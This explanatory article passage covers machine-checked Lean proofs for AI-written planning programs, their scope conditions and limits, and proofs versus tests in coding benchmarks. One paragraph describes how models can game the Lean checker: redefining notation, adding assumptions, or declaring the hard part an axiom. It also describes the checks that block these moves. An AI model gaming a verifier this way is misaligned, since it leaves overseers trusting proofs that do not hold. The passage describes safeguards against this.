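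First, an ordinary converter translates the domain into Lean without using a language model. It turns each object into a number and each predicate into a function that returns true or false. For example, if nut1 is object 3, `loose` returns true for 3 when nut1 is loose. Goals need a third value, "none", for atoms that the goal does not mention. The converter also writes one function for each action's preconditions and another for its effects.

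Two more functions extend these to whole plans. `ValidPlan` requires each action's preconditions to hold when that action is applied, and `runPlan` computes the final state. Together with a check that the final state meets the goal, they do the same job as VAL.

Next, people write the conditions that an instance must meet. `ValidInit` covers the initial state and `ValidGoal` covers the goal, which may depend on the initial state. In Spanner, the conditions include these:

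- There are at least as many spanners as nuts.
- No path leads from a location back to itself.
- Every nut is loose at the start.
- The goal is to tighten every nut.

Lean can express the second condition for paths of any length, so the conditions do not limit instance size. The researchers also supply some facts that remain true throughout a plan, such as every nut being either loose or tight, and the model has to prove that no action breaks them.

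The theorem then has the same form in every domain. If π is the plan that the program returns for initial state *s* and goal *g*, then

∀*s* ∀*g*: ValidInit(*s*) ∧ ValidGoal(*s*, *g*) → ValidPlan(π, *s*) ∧ SatisfiesGoal(runPlan(π, *s*), *g*)

In words, for every initial state and goal that meet the conditions, the program's plan can be executed and reaches the goal.

GPT-5.6 Sol writes the program in Lean from the earlier paper's pseudocode strategies, which the researchers checked and sometimes revised. The program must pass six debugging tasks, and VAL checks the plans. The first version passed in ten of the 13 domains, and the other three needed one correction.

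The model then tries to prove the theorem. In the basic method, it writes the whole proof at once and gets up to six chances to correct it. This worked in seven domains. In the other six, the model replied that the proof was too complex to write at once, so the researchers switched to an iterative method. The model first writes an outline of smaller statements, some of which it may leave unproved at first. Lean checks the statements one at a time, and the model corrects each one that fails. The process stops without a proof only if the same statement fails six times in a row. This method produced a complete proof in five of the six domains.

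| Domain | Method | Model responses for the proof | Total minutes, including the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Basic | 3 | 9 |
| Ferry | Basic | 3 | 12 |
| Hiking | Basic | 2 | 12 |
| Delivery | Basic | 3 | 13 |
| Grippers | Basic | 3 | 13 |
| Logistics | Basic | 3 | 20 |
| Satellite | Basic | 4 | 27 |
| Miconic | Iterative | 11 | 25 |
| Blocksworld | Iterative | 24 | 30 |
| Goldminer | Iterative | 36 | 47 |
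| Spanner | Iterative | 36 | 49 |
| Rovers | Iterative | 45 | 54 |

The thirteenth domain, Transport, has a program but no proof. The program solved all 60 tasks in the easy and medium test sets of the 2023 competition. If these tasks were independent random draws, its failure rate could still be as high as 4.9%. For Rovers, none of the Python programs in the earlier paper solved every task, so the researchers had no perfect program to review by hand. They now have a Lean program with a proof.

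Models that write Lean sometimes find ways to get a file accepted without proving what they should. Stein and colleagues use four checks to prevent this:

- They reject code that changes how Lean reads later code, such as new notation. Otherwise, the model could redefine a symbol so that the same text states something weaker.
- They confirm that the final file contains the required theorem word for word. This stops the model from adding an assumption that makes the theorem easier to prove.
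- They check that the proof relies only on Lean's standard axioms. Without this check, the model could simply declare the hard part to be an axiom.
- They rebuild the whole file from scratch and run a separate checker on it, in case an error slipped through while Lean was checking the file piece by piece.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof for the printed Spanner program depends heavily on the conditions. The program walks the man to the end of the path, picks up every usable spanner on the way, and tightens every loose nut. Its main function receives the goal but never uses it. The proof is still correct because every goal that meets the conditions is to tighten all the nuts.

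Three small probes, worked out from the code, break these conditions:

- There are two nuts and one spanner, and the goal is to tighten only nut2. The program uses the spanner on whichever nut comes first in the list of objects, so it may tighten nut1 and leave nut2 loose.
- There are two nuts and two spanners, and the goal requires nut1 to be tight and nut2 to stay loose. The program tightens both.
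- One nut is halfway along the path. The program tries to tighten it from the gate, and the action is invalid.

All three are solvable, and none contradicts the theorem, because each breaks at least one condition.

The program can also solve some instances that the usual generator never produces. It looks up the man's location and checks which spanners he is carrying, so he can start partway along the path with a spanner, as long as he can still get enough of them. The theorem covers this case only if its conditions on the initial state allow it. A proof may therefore cover fewer instances than the program solves.

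Stein and colleagues based the conditions largely on the existing instance generators, along with example problems, domain descriptions and the domain files. Their proofs make this scope explicit and cover instances of every size within it, but they do not widen it or settle which instances should count as part of a domain. An owner who wants to include cars that start aboard the ferry has to relax `ValidInit` and obtain a new proof, and perhaps a new program. If the attempt fails, the owner does not learn whether the program is wrong or the proof was too hard to find, but can often find out in seconds with a probe.

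The conditions must also exclude unsolvable instances, which would make the theorem false because no program can solve them. The researchers left out Minigrid and Visitall because solvability is hard to specify for them. But if the conditions are so strict that two of them contradict each other, no instance meets them all, and the theorem is true of any program. Proving in Lean that one ordinary instance meets all the conditions would show that they don't contradict each other.

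The conditions must also hold when the program runs, and Pereira and colleagues' planner checks that they do. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic, along with a proof that it never overestimates the number of actions left. With such a heuristic, A*, a standard search method, returns a shortest plan. The proof relies on assumptions about the instance, for example that no block has two others directly on top of it. The planner tests these assumptions before each search and does not use the heuristic if one fails.

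The planner refused three of the 1,170 test tasks, all in Cisterns, a domain about moving water between tanks. Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans, solved one of the three. The model chose the assumptions itself, and they only had to allow the 20 training tasks for that domain. Pereira and colleagues suggest that more varied training tasks might have led to a heuristic that covered the three refused tasks. In Stein and colleagues' method, people fix the conditions in advance, so the model cannot narrow them to make its proof easier.

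Overall, the planner solved 348 tasks within five minutes each, compared with 272 for Scorpion. The heuristics and proofs cost about $17 per domain.

Neither system proves everything it relies on. Pereira and colleagues say theirs assumes the correctness of the program that reads PDDL files, Lean's own software, and their Lean definitions of what PDDL means. Stein and colleagues' proofs depend on their converter, which they support with a written argument that Lean does not check. Their theorem also sets no limit on running time or plan length, and it applies to the Lean program, not to a Python program with the same strategy. A proved plan can still fail in practice if the domain file describes the real ferry incorrectly.

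### Proofs and tests for other code

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs as well as tests. One of their reasons is that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. A proof covers all inputs, including the rare ones.

They also measured how often models could supply such proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote short functions in Lean, each of which came with a formal specification and some tests. If the code passed the tests, the same model had 50 attempts to prove that it met the specification. If none succeeded, the model had another 50 attempts to prove that the code violated the specification on some input.

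| Model and benchmark | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | 142 | 29 | 0 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1, Verina | 136 | 35 | 0 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | 60 | 1 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.1, VeriBench | 44 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

Amrollahi and colleagues think that most of the undecided programs may be correct, since the tasks are simple and the models found no counterexamples. These two models could rarely prove their code correct, even when it probably was. GPT-5.6 Sol's 12 proofs in 13 planning domains suggest that newer models are much better at this, although Stein and colleagues gave that model a checked strategy and many ready-made lemmas.

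Even with better provers, the specification still has to be correct. Suppose a specification for a sorting function requires the output to be in order but omits the requirement that it contain the same items as the input. A function that always returns an empty list then meets the specification, and a model can prove that it does. Specifications take less work in planning, because the domain file already defines a valid plan and people only have to add the conditions on instances. Most other software needs a new specification for each function.

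Amrollahi and colleagues also wrote specifications for six real bugs from SWE-Bench. Each specification distinguishes the faulty code from the later fix, while the project's tests do not. So a specification can describe such bugs, but developers had already found and fixed all six. It is much harder to think of the right condition to specify before anyone has seen the bug. For example, a specification for the Django password function would have caught the faulty patches only if its author had thought of passwords that are not text.

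### A scope statement for a Ferry program

Whatever the method, the owner should write down what the program accepts and the evidence that it works. The example below describes one of the Ferry programs that GPT-4o wrote for Stein and colleagues.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Accepted initial states | The ferry is empty and at one location. Every car is at one location. The ferry can sail directly between any two locations. |
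| Accepted goals | Every car has one destination, which may be where it starts. The goal does not mention the ferry. |
| Size | Any number of cars and locations, according to a manual review. The largest test had 116 objects. |
| Known failures | A car starts aboard, the goal gives a location for the ferry, or the goal requires a car to be aboard. |
| Method of checking | VAL checked the plans for the evaluation tasks, each in four input orders with a 45-second limit. The researchers also read the code. This program has no machine-checked proof. |

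Coverage needs a table of its own, because a single percentage would hide the differences between subsets.

| Kind of instance | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted initial state and goal | 275 of 275 solved | Tests; failure rate at most 1.1% if the tasks were independent draws |
| A car starts aboard | Expected to fail | Code review only |
| The goal gives a location for the ferry | Expected to fail, unless the ferry happens to finish there | Code review only |
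| The goal requires a car to be aboard | Expected to fail | Code review only |
| Some cars have no destination | Unknown | None |

Suppose the owner adds code that starts by putting ashore any car already on the ferry, and the new version passes all 59 unseen probes. The second row then becomes "59 of 59 solved, failure rate below 5%", and the accepted initial states can include a ferry with a car aboard. For a program with a Lean proof, the first row would give the theorem and its exact conditions. Any change to the domain file requires a new statement, because the same code may fail under different rules.
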